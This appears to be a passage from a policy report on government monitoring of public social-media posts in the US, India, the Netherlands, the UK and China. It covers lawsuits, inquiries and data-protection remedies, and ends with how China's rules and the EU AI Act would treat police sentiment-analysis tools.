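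Federal rules restrict shared criminal intelligence files on people's political views unless there is reasonable suspicion of a crime. They mainly cover files on identifiable people and organisations, so a bulletin quoting unnamed users may fall outside them. The user who joked about *Dune* would have no reason to know the bulletin existed and no obvious way to correct it.

In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking, a method of extracting gas.

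### Geofeedia and Portland

Platforms have sometimes stopped such monitoring by cutting off access to their data. Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold police a map of social media posts by location. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California published records showing that Geofeedia had promoted its product as a way to monitor protests against police killings. In a case study from Baltimore, the company described how police ran photographs from social media through facial recognition to find protesters with outstanding warrants and arrest them in the crowd. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter ended Geofeedia's access to their data feeds. This badly damaged Geofeedia, which depended on the feeds, but a contractor can still collect public posts with a crawler or by hand.

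In a report dated January 2021, DHS lawyers reviewed how the department's intelligence office had monitored the protests in Portland, Oregon, in the summer of 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd. They found that the office had sent out poorly trained and inexperienced staff to collect social media posts, under pressure from senior officials to find organised extremism. Staff compiled files on people arrested at the protests, including some with no demonstrated connection to terrorism. The office also circulated intelligence reports about journalists who had published its leaked documents.

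The department therefore knew years before the Amivero order that a search for threats could turn into collecting files on protesters and journalists. The 2021 reviewers attributed much of the problem to training and leadership. Better training would not fix the later request, under which contractors were to count criticism from the start, because it would only make the count more reliable.

### Reading foreign students' posts

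A misread post has greater consequences for people whose right to stay in the country depends on the government. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department had started "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas or other groups that the United States classes as terrorist. In June 2025 the department began telling student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public.

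A government can legitimately refuse a visa to someone who recruits for a terrorist group, and a public post may be the best evidence of that recruiting. But software that searches for sympathy with Hamas has to distinguish it from sympathy with Palestinians, criticism of Israel, news reporting and sarcasm, and the department has not published the software's error rates. In an earlier review, in 2021, US intelligence officials concluded that collecting visa applicants' social media usernames had added "no value" to screening, according to documents obtained by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

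The best evidence of how officials chose which students and academics to investigate comes from a lawsuit, and it suggests that AI mattered less than the programme's publicity implied. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. At trial that July, an official from ICE's investigative branch testified that his team had looked into more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States.

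On 30 September 2025 Judge William Young ruled in Boston that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. In January 2026 he set a remedy limited to non-citizens who had belonged to either association during the case. If the government changed their immigration status, courts would presume that it was retaliating, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

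Three unions, including the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students, filed a separate case in New York in October 2025 challenging the online surveillance itself. This makes their case more directly relevant to public-opinion monitoring than the professors' case, and probably harder to win.

### Why a chilling effect is hard to prove in court

The First Amendment argument against these programmes is that the government may not punish lawful speech or try to deter it because of the opinion expressed. Threats are an exception, but under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Comparing an official to a Nazi and predicting that they will have a bad conscience falls far short of that standard. Lauren Regan, a lawyer for several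 people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that none of the cases she had seen came close to meeting it.

People whose posts the government reads but does not punish may be unable to sue, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered or face a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the US Army for collecting information on civilian protest, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. They argued that the mere existence of this surveillance discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that a "subjective 'chill'" could not replace evidence of a specific present harm or a specific threat of future harm.

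A later decision, *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), made it harder to rely on changed behaviour as proof of injury. Lawyers and journalists said they had spent money on travel to avoid telephone calls that the government might intercept. The court, again divided five to four, held that people cannot create an injury by taking costly precautions against surveillance that they merely fear. Deleting old posts for fear of ICE's contractors looks rather similar. ICE also does not notify people whose posts it collects, so they can seldom prove that it collected anything.

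Streever did not have this problem, because agents had come to his home and left a written warning that he could point to as a specific threat. The professors could point to real arrests, including that of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had helped write an article for her university's newspaper. The threat of punishment for supporting Palestinians also deterred a critic of Hamas. Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University, testified that after the arrests she cancelled research travel to the Middle East and dropped plans for an article criticising Hamas from a feminist perspective.

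In a survey the unions offered as evidence, more than 80% of the non-citizen UAW members who responded and knew about the surveillance said they had changed what they did on social media. Among respondents from the Communications Workers of America, another of the three unions, the figure was over 40%. These percentages probably overstate the effect on all members, because worried people are more likely to know about the programme and to answer a survey about it. But the plaintiffs only need to show that some of their members, or the unions themselves, suffered a real injury, not how many people censored themselves.

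In the 1980s, agents of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, ICE's predecessor, secretly recorded services at Arizona churches that sheltered Central American refugees. A federal appeals court ruled in 1989 that the churches could sue because members had stopped attending, which harmed the churches' work. A union whose members stop joining its online campaigns can make a similar argument, but a court might think that reading public posts is less intrusive than going into churches to record services.

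Research outside the courtroom also suggests that surveillance changes behaviour. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by at least a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The study measured what people did instead of asking them, so it avoids the main weakness of the unions' survey. It covers reading and not posting, and other news may have contributed to the fall. But readers of an encyclopaedia had much less to fear than a foreign student who criticises the government, so the effect on such students may be larger.

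### How private is a public post?

The agencies' main legal defence is that anyone can read a public post. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but courts have generally held that it does not protect what someone knowingly shows to the public. According to ICE's privacy assessment, people can avoid collection by not posting or by limiting who sees their posts. DHS told the Monitor that it respects civil liberties and does not conduct mass surveillance.

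The usual reply is that combining many posts reveals things that no single post does. Suppose a woman criticises ICE under a nickname. Anyone can see her photographs of her car and the café where she has breakfast, and a friend's comment that mentions her daughter's school. A contractor who combines these with vehicle records and facial recognition can find out her name, her address and where she will be the next morning.

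ICE accepts this reasoning when its own staff are at risk. Its request included monthly assessments of what a stranger could learn about senior officials by combining public records, social media and information about their spouses and children. The purpose was to remove details that an enemy could use. By the same reasoning, scattered public facts about a critic reveal more when ICE collects them.

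In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of records showing where a person's phone has been, even though the phone company already holds them, because together the records reveal so much about a person's life. The court described its decision as narrow, and people choose to publish posts, whereas phone location records are created automatically. It is therefore uncertain whether the same reasoning would protect a collection of someone's posts.

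Congress could set a clearer limit on monitoring, but two of the most relevant bills deal only with particular tools or sources of data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced in February 2026, would ban ICE and the border agency from using facial recognition. Together the bills would make it harder to identify a person, but neither would stop a contractor from reading that person's posts and classifying them as negative.

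The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it exempts records "within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity", and ICE can argue that protecting its officers is such an activity. The act also covers only citizens and permanent residents, not foreign students. Congress could narrow the exception to cases where an agency has a specific reason to suspect a crime. ICE could still investigate a threat to an officer, but it would have a much weaker legal basis for keeping Streever's email on file.

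## Three programmes challenged in India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

Opponents of monitoring in India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have had some success without winning a final court judgment. India's government dropped a planned system in 2018 while a case against it was before the Supreme Court. The Dutch army's monitoring centre closed in 2020 after a newspaper exposed it, and an official inquiry followed. In the UK, campaigners and legislators obtained records from a unit that had logged critics of the government's pandemic policies, but the unit continued under a new name.

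### India: a tender withdrawn before a ruling

In April 2018 Broadcast Engineering Consultants India Limited (BECIL), a state-owned company under the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, invited bids for a "Social Media Communication Hub". The system was to "collect Digital media chatter", according to the tender as quoted by Youth Ki Awaaz (2018), an Indian website for young writers. It would cover the main social platforms, blogs and news sites, and label the sentiment of posts in several languages.

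The software was also supposed to log conversations with individual users and merge the logs across platforms, giving officials a "360 degree view" of the people creating buzz about a subject. The tender also asked for ways to improve public perception of the country and encourage nationalistic feelings. One contract would have paid for aggregate monitoring, individual monitoring and public-opinion guidance. The ministry described the hub as a way to spread information about its policies, but that does not require personal profiles.

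Mahua Moitra, then a state legislator from the opposition Trinamool Congress, petitioned the Supreme Court to stop the project. She relied on the right to privacy, which the court had recognised as fundamental the year before. At a hearing on 13 July 2018, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud said that the hub would be "like creating a surveillance state". On 3 August the attorney general told the court that the government was withdrawing the tender and would review the project, and the court closed the case.

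Moitra succeeded before the new system had collected any posts, and she did not have to prove that anyone was watching her, which American plaintiffs have often failed to do. But the court never ruled, so it did not settle what a ministry may collect or whether it may build such profiles. A ministry with a similar plan would have only a judge's remark as guidance.

The withdrawal may also have left older monitoring in place. In December 2015, BECIL sought a contractor to run a hub of the same name around the clock (*Selection of an agency at Social Media Communication Hub*). A trade report, *I&B Ministry mandates BECIL to undertake bidding for social media agency*, describes two tenders for that hub, one for responding to users and another for monitoring. At some point BECIL also invited bids for a hub for the Election Commission (*Selection of agency for Social Media Communication HUB*).

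Indian governments have kept buying related services. In May 2020 BECIL sought firms to detect disinformation on social media, and in March 2025 the state of Maharashtra approved a centre to sort news coverage of the government into positive and negative. BECIL's latest notices are mostly about publicity. In late December 2025 it sought agencies to create content and engage audiences for government clients, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *BECIL hunts for partners to manage govt clients' SM projects*. BECIL's *Empanelment of professional agency/ies for Ideation, conceptualization and effective operation* (2026), a tender dated 7 July, covers social media publicity for the state of Madhya Pradesh. These contracts may involve some monitoring, because an agency that answers the public has to read what people write, but they are not evidence that anyone has rebuilt the 2018 system.

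An Indian who suspects that a ministry has stored her public posts has little chance of seeing the stored copies or having them deleted. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and it gives the example of a woman who blogs her views. Anyone challenging the storage could still rely on the constitutional right to privacy, but would first have to find out about the system, as Moitra did from a published tender.

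### The Netherlands: closed in weeks, explained in two years

In March 2020 the Dutch army started the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), which used public sources, including social media, to analyse how the pandemic was affecting society and what might happen next. The topics it covered included disinformation and opposition to the lockdown.

The army had a plausible reason for wanting this information. Soldiers were helping with the pandemic response, and arsonists were attacking phone masts because of a rumour that 5G spread the virus. A commander sending troops to support a hospital would want to know if a similar rumour was spreading about the hospital. The foreword to *Grondslag gezocht*, the report of the official commission of inquiry (Onderzoekscommissie LIMC), expresses great appreciation for the armed forces' help in the crisis.

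Dutch soldiers normally support civilian authorities at home only when those authorities ask. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, critics of the centre therefore focused more on its legality than on the accuracy of its reports. Salima Belhaj, of the liberal party D66, raised the lack of a request for assistance, the legal basis and the minister's role, and treated data protection as secondary. She said the ministry had carried out a military operation on Dutch territory under the guise of an experiment, an objection that would apply even if the centre's reports were accurate.

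The newspaper NRC Handelsblad revealed the centre's activities on 16 November 2020, and the centre stopped work that month. The data protection officer of the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2021) then investigated and concluded in a March 2021 report that the centre had broken data-protection law. The officer works inside the ministry but supervises its use of personal data independently.

Parliament also wanted an outside inquiry. In *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament, the defence minister named Harm Brouwer, a former chair of the committee that oversees the Dutch intelligence services, to lead it. Brouwer chose the other members himself. The *Instellingsbesluit Commissie van onderzoek Land Information Manoeuvre Centre* (2022), the decree that created the commission, required it to find out how officials had decided to set up and run the centre and to examine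 the military law involved.

In its report, whose title means "Legal basis sought", the commission found that the centre had no legal basis for its work. The commission gave the report to the ministry on 23 December 2022, according to a Dutch Ministry of Defence note, and the minister sent it to parliament on 13 January 2023. The centre had operated for eight months. The public received this explanation almost 26 months after NRC's article.

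An inquiry can question the people who made the decisions and establish who knew what, which the Indian court never had to do. But it comes late and offers little to the people whose data was collected. Under EU data-protection rules, Dutch residents could ask to see their data, object to its use or have it erased, but they had no reason to ask an army unit they had never heard of. Even after the centre closed, a person who asked on 3 June 2021 for the ministry's reconstruction of events and the legal advice behind it waited until 26 October for a decision, according to the ministry's reply, *Besluit op uw Wob-verzoek* (2021).

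### The British unit and the people it logged

The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit began work in the culture department in 2019. It moved to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 and became the National Security Online Information Team that October. The government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, published in June 2023, says the unit's purpose is to understand harmful false claims aimed at British audiences. The fact sheet's examples from the pandemic are the claim that bleach cures COVID-19 and calls to burn down 5G masts.

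The unit can publish a rebuttal, start an awareness campaign or refer a post to the platform that carries it. Under the fact sheet's rules, a referred post must pose a demonstrable risk to public health, public safety or national security and appear to break the platform's terms. The government says that it never orders a platform to remove anything, and that over 95% of the unit's referrals since Russia's invasion of Ukraine concerned state-backed disinformation.

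Contractors do some of the unit's monitoring. The unit commissioned reports from the AI firm Logically, according to the Kris Yotam Wiki's *Counter disinformation unit*. It later hired the firm Crisp Thinking to help analyse social media, according to its privacy notice, DSIT's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024).

DSIT has also been developing its own software. The notice *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023) describes a prototype that collects public posts so that analysts can follow false stories, see which behaviour spreads them and detect attempts to manipulate the discussion. Both notices rule out automated decisions and profiling of individuals. Neither gives an error rate, so the public cannot tell how often the analysis mistakes sincere critics for a coordinated campaign.

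Some critics used subject access requests, which let people ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, to find out what the unit held on them. Dozens of public figures made such requests for *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023), an investigation by the British civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch. The Conservative MP David Davis appeared in the files as "critical of the Government" after he questioned the mathematics behind Imperial College's pandemic forecasts, according to *Britain's expanding censorship machine* (Attenborough, 2025), an article for the Free Speech Union, another campaign group. The Law Gazette reported that the government's counter-disinformation units had flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

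The government's fact sheet says that the unit "does not, and has never, monitored individuals". Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government's 'fact sheet' on the Counter Disinformation Unit* replies that the access requests produced hundreds of pages, with Twitter handles and other identifying details. Both statements can be literally true, because an analyst who searches for criticism of pandemic forecasts may record what Davis said without searching for Davis.

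Under the unit's later internal policy, analysts must search for content instead of people, but the same person may turn up repeatedly. Big Brother Watch's *Government's secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) published the policy and criticised its promise not to capture "genuine political debate", because officials decide which debate is genuine. The policy also forbids referring posts by journalists, political parties and elected officials to platforms. The unit could therefore log Davis's posts but not refer them, while it could do both with posts by ordinary users.

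According to the fact sheet, the Rapid Response Unit, a Cabinet Office team that operated from 2018 to 2022, "never had any contact with social media companies". This denial is harder to reconcile with the records, because Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth Freedom of Information Requests* (2023) lists documents under the heading "Rapid Response Unit demanding Facebook remove British social media posts". Unless another team passed on the demand, either the fact sheet or the heading must be wrong.

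The army was involved too. A whistleblower from its 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, told Big Brother Watch that soldiers had used sentiment analysis to learn what people thought of the government's handling of the pandemic. That has little to do with countering false claims about bleach or phone masts. A government can reasonably want to know whether people trust its health advice, but it could have found out through an opinion poll, without soldiers reading people's posts.

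### When the records disappear

Big Brother Watch reports that the government's referrals to platforms fell by 95% after the group published its investigation in January 2023. The group credits its campaign, although the end of the pandemic emergency probably also reduced the number of posts to refer. According to the Free Speech Union, the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee questioned the unit's transparency and reach and recommended an independent review.

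The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was easier to satisfy. It looked into the unit after a newspaper article in June 2023 and closed the case on 2 August, based on information from the department. In its closure letter, the ICO (2023) noted that the unit had a privacy notice, a data-protection policy and a risk assessment, but described no check of the files on critics. DCMS had published the privacy notice, *Counter-Disinformation Unit* (2023), only that March, about four years after the unit began.

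On paper, people in the UK now have good remedies. According to the unit's privacy notice, they can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected, object to the processing and request deletion if keeping the data is no longer justified. They can also complain to the ICO or go to court. The unit usually keeps raw samples for up to three months and finished reports for up to two years.

Quick deletion protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence a person would need for a complaint. Someone who hears about the unit six months after criticising a minister may be told truthfully that it holds nothing about her, and she will not learn whether an analyst read her post or sent it to a platform. Big Brother Watch's lawyers advised that a legal challenge would have little or no chance of success without a person known to have been affected.

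In January 2025 someone made a freedom-of-information request to DSIT for Crisp Thinking's reports on the 2024 general election from one week in June 2024. Less than seven months after that week, the department had deleted all but one of them. It also refused, on national security grounds, to say how many posts it had referred to platforms that June. During the ICO's investigation, it disclosed that it had referred ten posts and released a redacted copy of the surviving report.

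In its *Decision notice* of November 2025, the ICO ruled that the department could keep the rest of the report secret. The report concerned suspected interference by a foreign state, and an adversary could learn from it which stories the unit was following. That is a good reason for redactions but a much less convincing one for hiding the number ten, as the department seems to have accepted once the ICO got involved.

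### The 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media users soon falsely identified the attacker as a Muslim migrant called "Ali al-Shakati", as *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure* (Manzi and Rose, 2025) describes. Riots spread across the country, and crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers.

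The unit contacted platforms during the riots, and some of its emails to TikTok became public because a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed them from the company. On 3 August an official warned TikTok about anti-immigrant content and "concerning narratives" about a "two-tier" police system, the claim that police treated white protesters more harshly than others. The next day an official flagged a video that scrolled through a rejected freedom-of-information request about the location of asylum hotels and described asylum seekers as "undocumented fighting age males". According to Attenborough, the official asked TikTok to assess the video and mentioned a "definite sense of urgency".

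According to Cook's *Secretive Whitehall 'spy' unit used by Government to target social media posts*, the unit asked what TikTok was doing about such content but did not ask for the posts to be removed. A government spokesman quoted in GB News' *'Who decides what is concerning?'* later made "no apologies" for flagging posts that broke platforms' rules and could lead to violence.

A government's request still differs from an ordinary user's complaint. DSIT has "trusted flagger" status with the major platforms, a minister said in a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2024). This status probably makes a platform more likely to look at a post quickly. In District T, in China, staff hid their connection to the government when they reported posts. British officials told TikTok who they were, but the unit's privacy notice does not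 commit them to telling the post's author.

The hotel video was difficult to judge. Rioters were trying to set fire to asylum hotels that weekend, so a post about the hotels' locations could have been dangerous. But the government had rejected the request for those locations, and a video of the refusal would not normally reveal an address. The complaint about two-tier policing was easier to judge, because people are entitled to criticise the police whether or not the criticism is fair. The Langfang police model also treated such criticism as a risk.

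The unit made 180 referrals in 2024, but nobody outside the government can easily check whether its referrals helped. When asked in May 2025 what proportion of the referred posts platforms had removed, the government replied that the decision was up to the platforms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025). Publishing that proportion each year would at least show how often platforms disagreed with the unit about whether posts broke their rules.

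### Police monitoring since 2025

The riots also led ministers to give the police a national monitoring team. According to the Free Speech Union (2025), the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee had recommended stronger national monitoring in April 2025, after finding that police forces struggled to follow fast-moving threats online. In a letter dated 17 July, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, said the new team would monitor "social media intelligence" and advise local forces on how to use it.

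The Telegraph reported this as a plan to monitor "anti-migrant sentiment", but Barth's Notes' *Telegraph Whips Up Panic Over Police Using Social Media Intelligence* (2025) points out that the phrase is not in the letter. The minister's description could cover such sentiment, but it does not show that police are scoring people's views on immigration.

By August 2026 the team had passed 106 posts to local forces, according to the Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026). It sent 50 of them in June, when people in Southampton protested over the handling of the murder of a student, Henry Nowak. These are small numbers for a national team, which suggests it was selective about what it passed on. The figures don't show how many posts the team read, how many of the 106 contained threats, or what the forces did with them.

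A person whose post reaches a local police force has weaker rights than someone whose data the DSIT unit holds. British law gives people access to police data too, but the police can refuse if disclosure would harm an investigation. If the police take no action on the post, its author will probably never know they received it.

### Did false rumours justify the monitoring?

All three governments could point to real dangers. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers led Indian mobs to kill innocent people. In the Netherlands and the UK, the rumour about 5G led to attacks on phone masts, and anyone who believed that bleach cured COVID-19 could have died from drinking it. The Southport riots are the strongest British case. Dawes (2024), the head of the media regulator Ofcom, wrote to the technology secretary that accounts with over 100,000 followers had spread the falsehood about the attacker,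 and that people had used some platforms to encourage arson at mosques and asylum accommodation. Manzi and Rose think the platforms' failure to stop the false claims quickly may have contributed significantly to the violence.

Publishing the truth is not always enough to stop unrest. On 1 August 2024 a judge allowed the media to name the Southport attacker, who came from Cardiff and was not an asylum seeker, but the worst weekend of rioting followed. Officials needed to know which false claims were still spreading and where people were calling for attacks, and public posts were an obvious place to look.

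This justifies searching for a particular false claim or a call for violence during an emergency, deleting irrelevant posts soon afterwards, and telling the public how many referrals led to removals, but not a file entry about an MP who doubted a forecast or an army study of what people thought of the government. The argument fits India's plan even less well. The kidnapping rumours spread largely through private WhatsApp messages, which a system for reading public posts would have missed. The plan also called for advice on encouraging nationalism, which is not needed to rescue people from a mob.

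The Dutch case also shows that a good purpose is not enough. If the army needed to analyse society in a pandemic, parliament could have passed a law specifying who could ask for the analysis, which data the army could use and when it had to stop. The British unit had rules, but officials wrote them and ministers approved the subjects it covered. Davis could use data-protection law to find out what the unit had recorded, but that law did not limit how much political speech it could read.

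The UK government is now reorganising this work. It abolished DSIT in July 2026 and gave responsibility for "information resilience" to the culture department (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*). In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to counter disinformation by hostile states. The centre could bring together work now spread across several departments (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*).

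The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, has said the government is not interested in policing domestic political dissent. Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham's disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, doubts this will hold, because the public heard similar assurances about the 77th Brigade. Domestic and foreign work are also hard to separate in practice. RUSI's *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from a defence think tank, supports a specialised body but quotes an official review that called the division between the two "almost completely irrelevant" to the problem. A false story may start with a Russian account and spread through British people who believe it. Analysts following that story would have to read the British posts too, so the centre will need rules for what it keeps about their authors, even if its only target is Russia.

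## Two sets of rules: China and the European Union

China and the European Union (EU) both regulate algorithms according to risk, but they prioritise different risks. Chinese regulators are strictest with services that could sway public opinion or bring people together to act. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is strictest with systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Chinese law mostly leaves alone police software that monitors people's posts. EU law controls such software only partly, despite the AI Act's focus on harm to people.

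### China: services that could mobilise people

The Chinese rules focus on online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Regulators applied similar criteria to news services in 2017, according to China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Assessment of New Technologies or New applications*. In 2018 they extended these criteria to social media. The 2018 rules, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), cover forums, microblogs, chat groups, live streaming and short videos. They also cover any other service that lets the public express opinions or could incite people to "engage in specific activities". An app that families use to arrange a meeting outside a hospital would qualify, regardless of the meeting's purpose.

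A company with such a service must assess its security, or hire someone to do so, and report to the internet regulator and the police. It must report before it launches the service or adopts a technology that greatly changes the service's influence on public opinion. If the service has grown quickly or spread unlawful or harmful information, or if the company has received an official order, it has 30 working days to report.

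The assessment covers how well the company verifies users' real identities and logs their accounts, devices, network addresses and posts. It also covers the risk of "losing control over social mobilization" and the company's arrangements for giving data to police and security agencies. A service therefore counts as safer if the police can identify its users more easily. Under the rules, companies must protect personal data and handle complaints, and officials must keep what they learn confidential, but no one has to tell a user that the police have obtained the logs.

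China Media Project interprets the rules as preparation for shocks from new technologies. Later rules applied the same category to each new technology as it spread. Since March 2022, companies in this category have had to enter their recommendation algorithms in a national registry within ten working days of starting the service. In August 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published the first 30 entries, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

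The 2022 rules also protect users from companies. People can switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices or to influence public opinion with fake likes and comments. The automatic replies and upvotes that the Lanzhou traffic police wanted from the Eagle software seem to fit that last ban, but it applies to companies that provide recommendation services, not to a government office that posts on their platforms. The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream values", which is a form of public-opinion guidance.

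The generative AI measures of August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for chatbots and similar services in the same category. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so an LLM that sorts posts for officials and isn't open to the public would probably need neither the assessment nor the registration.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, has applied since November 2025 and sets numerical tests for these public services:

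| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts, read by people | 4,000 texts | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

To pass, a model can answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. The risks tested range from discrimination and breaches of privacy to subversion and harm to the country's image. None of these tests measures how often monitoring software mistakes a complaint for a threat.

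### What Chinese data-protection law requires of the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to state bodies. They may handle personal information only as far as their legal duties require and within their legal powers. Taken literally, this would rule out the District T office's campaign against people who mocked the mayor's clothes.

The exceptions leave a monitored person with little protection. A state body doesn't need consent to use personal data for its legal duties. It also doesn't have to tell people about this use if the law requires secrecy or if telling them would impede its work, and it can refuse them access to the data for the same reasons. The law lists religious beliefs, health and location among its examples of sensitive information, but not political opinions.

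Enforcement is also weak. When a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data-protection authorities can order it to stop and discipline the officials responsible. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates data protection nationally. If a resident of District T complained about monitoring by the local internet regulator, the same regulatory system could therefore be judging the complaint.

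### A police dashboard under the AI Act

Suppose police in an EU city expect a march against rent increases. They buy a dashboard that collects public posts about the march, labels each one as angry or calm, and shows the citywide share of angry posts every hour. Another screen ranks the 20 angriest accounts. The legal result depends mainly on whether the police use only the citywide share or the account ranking as well.

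The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Neither version will bind the courts. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably still follow the guidelines.

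The EU AI Act limits "emotion recognition" to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a system that scores anger in written posts appears to fall outside the term. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices also exclude text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. However, they treat the way a person types as biometric data, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). Some earlier drafts of the Act would have covered "states of mind" and inferences about groups, but legislators dropped both, according to Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

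The European Commission classifies as high-risk a system that scans the faces and voices of a concert audience and sends guards to wherever the mood turns aggressive. Police who sent officers to a march because of angry posts would not be using emotion recognition under the EU's rules. If their dashboard also analysed voices in livestreams from the march, it would count as emotion recognition and be high-risk. The distinction is odd because one of the Commission's concerns about emotion recognition is its limited reliability, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That is also true of text, as Chinese models' trouble with irony showed. The EU bans inferring emotions outright only in workplaces and schools.

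**Social scoring.** The Act bans scoring people or groups over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Sending a few more officers to the march would probably be acceptable, but it would not be acceptable to pass the account ranking to the city's housing office if the office then moved angry tenants down its waiting list.

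The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, a page of official draft examples, describes a system much like the account ranking. The system classifies users by sentiment, posting patterns and networks, and flags possible extremists. The page concludes that this is not social scoring because the monitoring is limited to radicalisation in specific settings. But that reasoning covers only treatment unrelated to the posts. If police kept a tenant away from the march because of her angry posts, the treatment would be closely related to the posts but could still be disproportionate.

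**Predicting crime.** The Act also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour. The ban covers predicting from angry posts alone who will throw stones, but not predicting who will join a lawful march, because joining one is not an offence. Software may still support an officer's assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as a tenant's photograph of petrol bombs he has made. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that such software is classed as high-risk rather than banned.

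The AI Act lists police profiling as a high-risk use when it is done to detect, investigate or prosecute crime. The AI Act Service Desk puts its example of an extremist-flagging system in this category. The account ranking is harder to classify if the police suspect nobody of a crime and just want to know who is angry. Read literally, the Act would then protect suspected extremists better than peaceful tenants. A court could avoid this by interpreting the detection of crime broadly, and most police forces would probably say they were looking for signs of violence.

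The European Commission says that analysing groups is not profiling if it involves no personal data, so the city score seems to be outside the list. The Commission's example is a system that estimates the terrorist threat to a district from intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments. The dashboard, however, labels posts by identifiable people before adding them up, so it processes personal data even if officers see only a percentage. The seller could reply that the software evaluates sentences and not their authors, but that reply would be much weaker if the software also used each author's past posts, as the sarcasm detector for Weibo did.

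The high-risk rules would still apply if the police hired a contractor, because the list covers systems used on their behalf. They would also apply if the software were split into parts that together served a high-risk purpose. Having an officer check every result would not exempt the system, since human involvement doesn't change what it is for.

### What the high-risk label would add, and when

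Under the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, look for bias in the data, and examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who sold the Langfang risk index in the EU for a high-risk use would therefore have to explain why it measured danger and not just attention.

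These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk systems that public authorities are already using by that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes their design. A police force that installed the dashboard in November 2027 and made no such change could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

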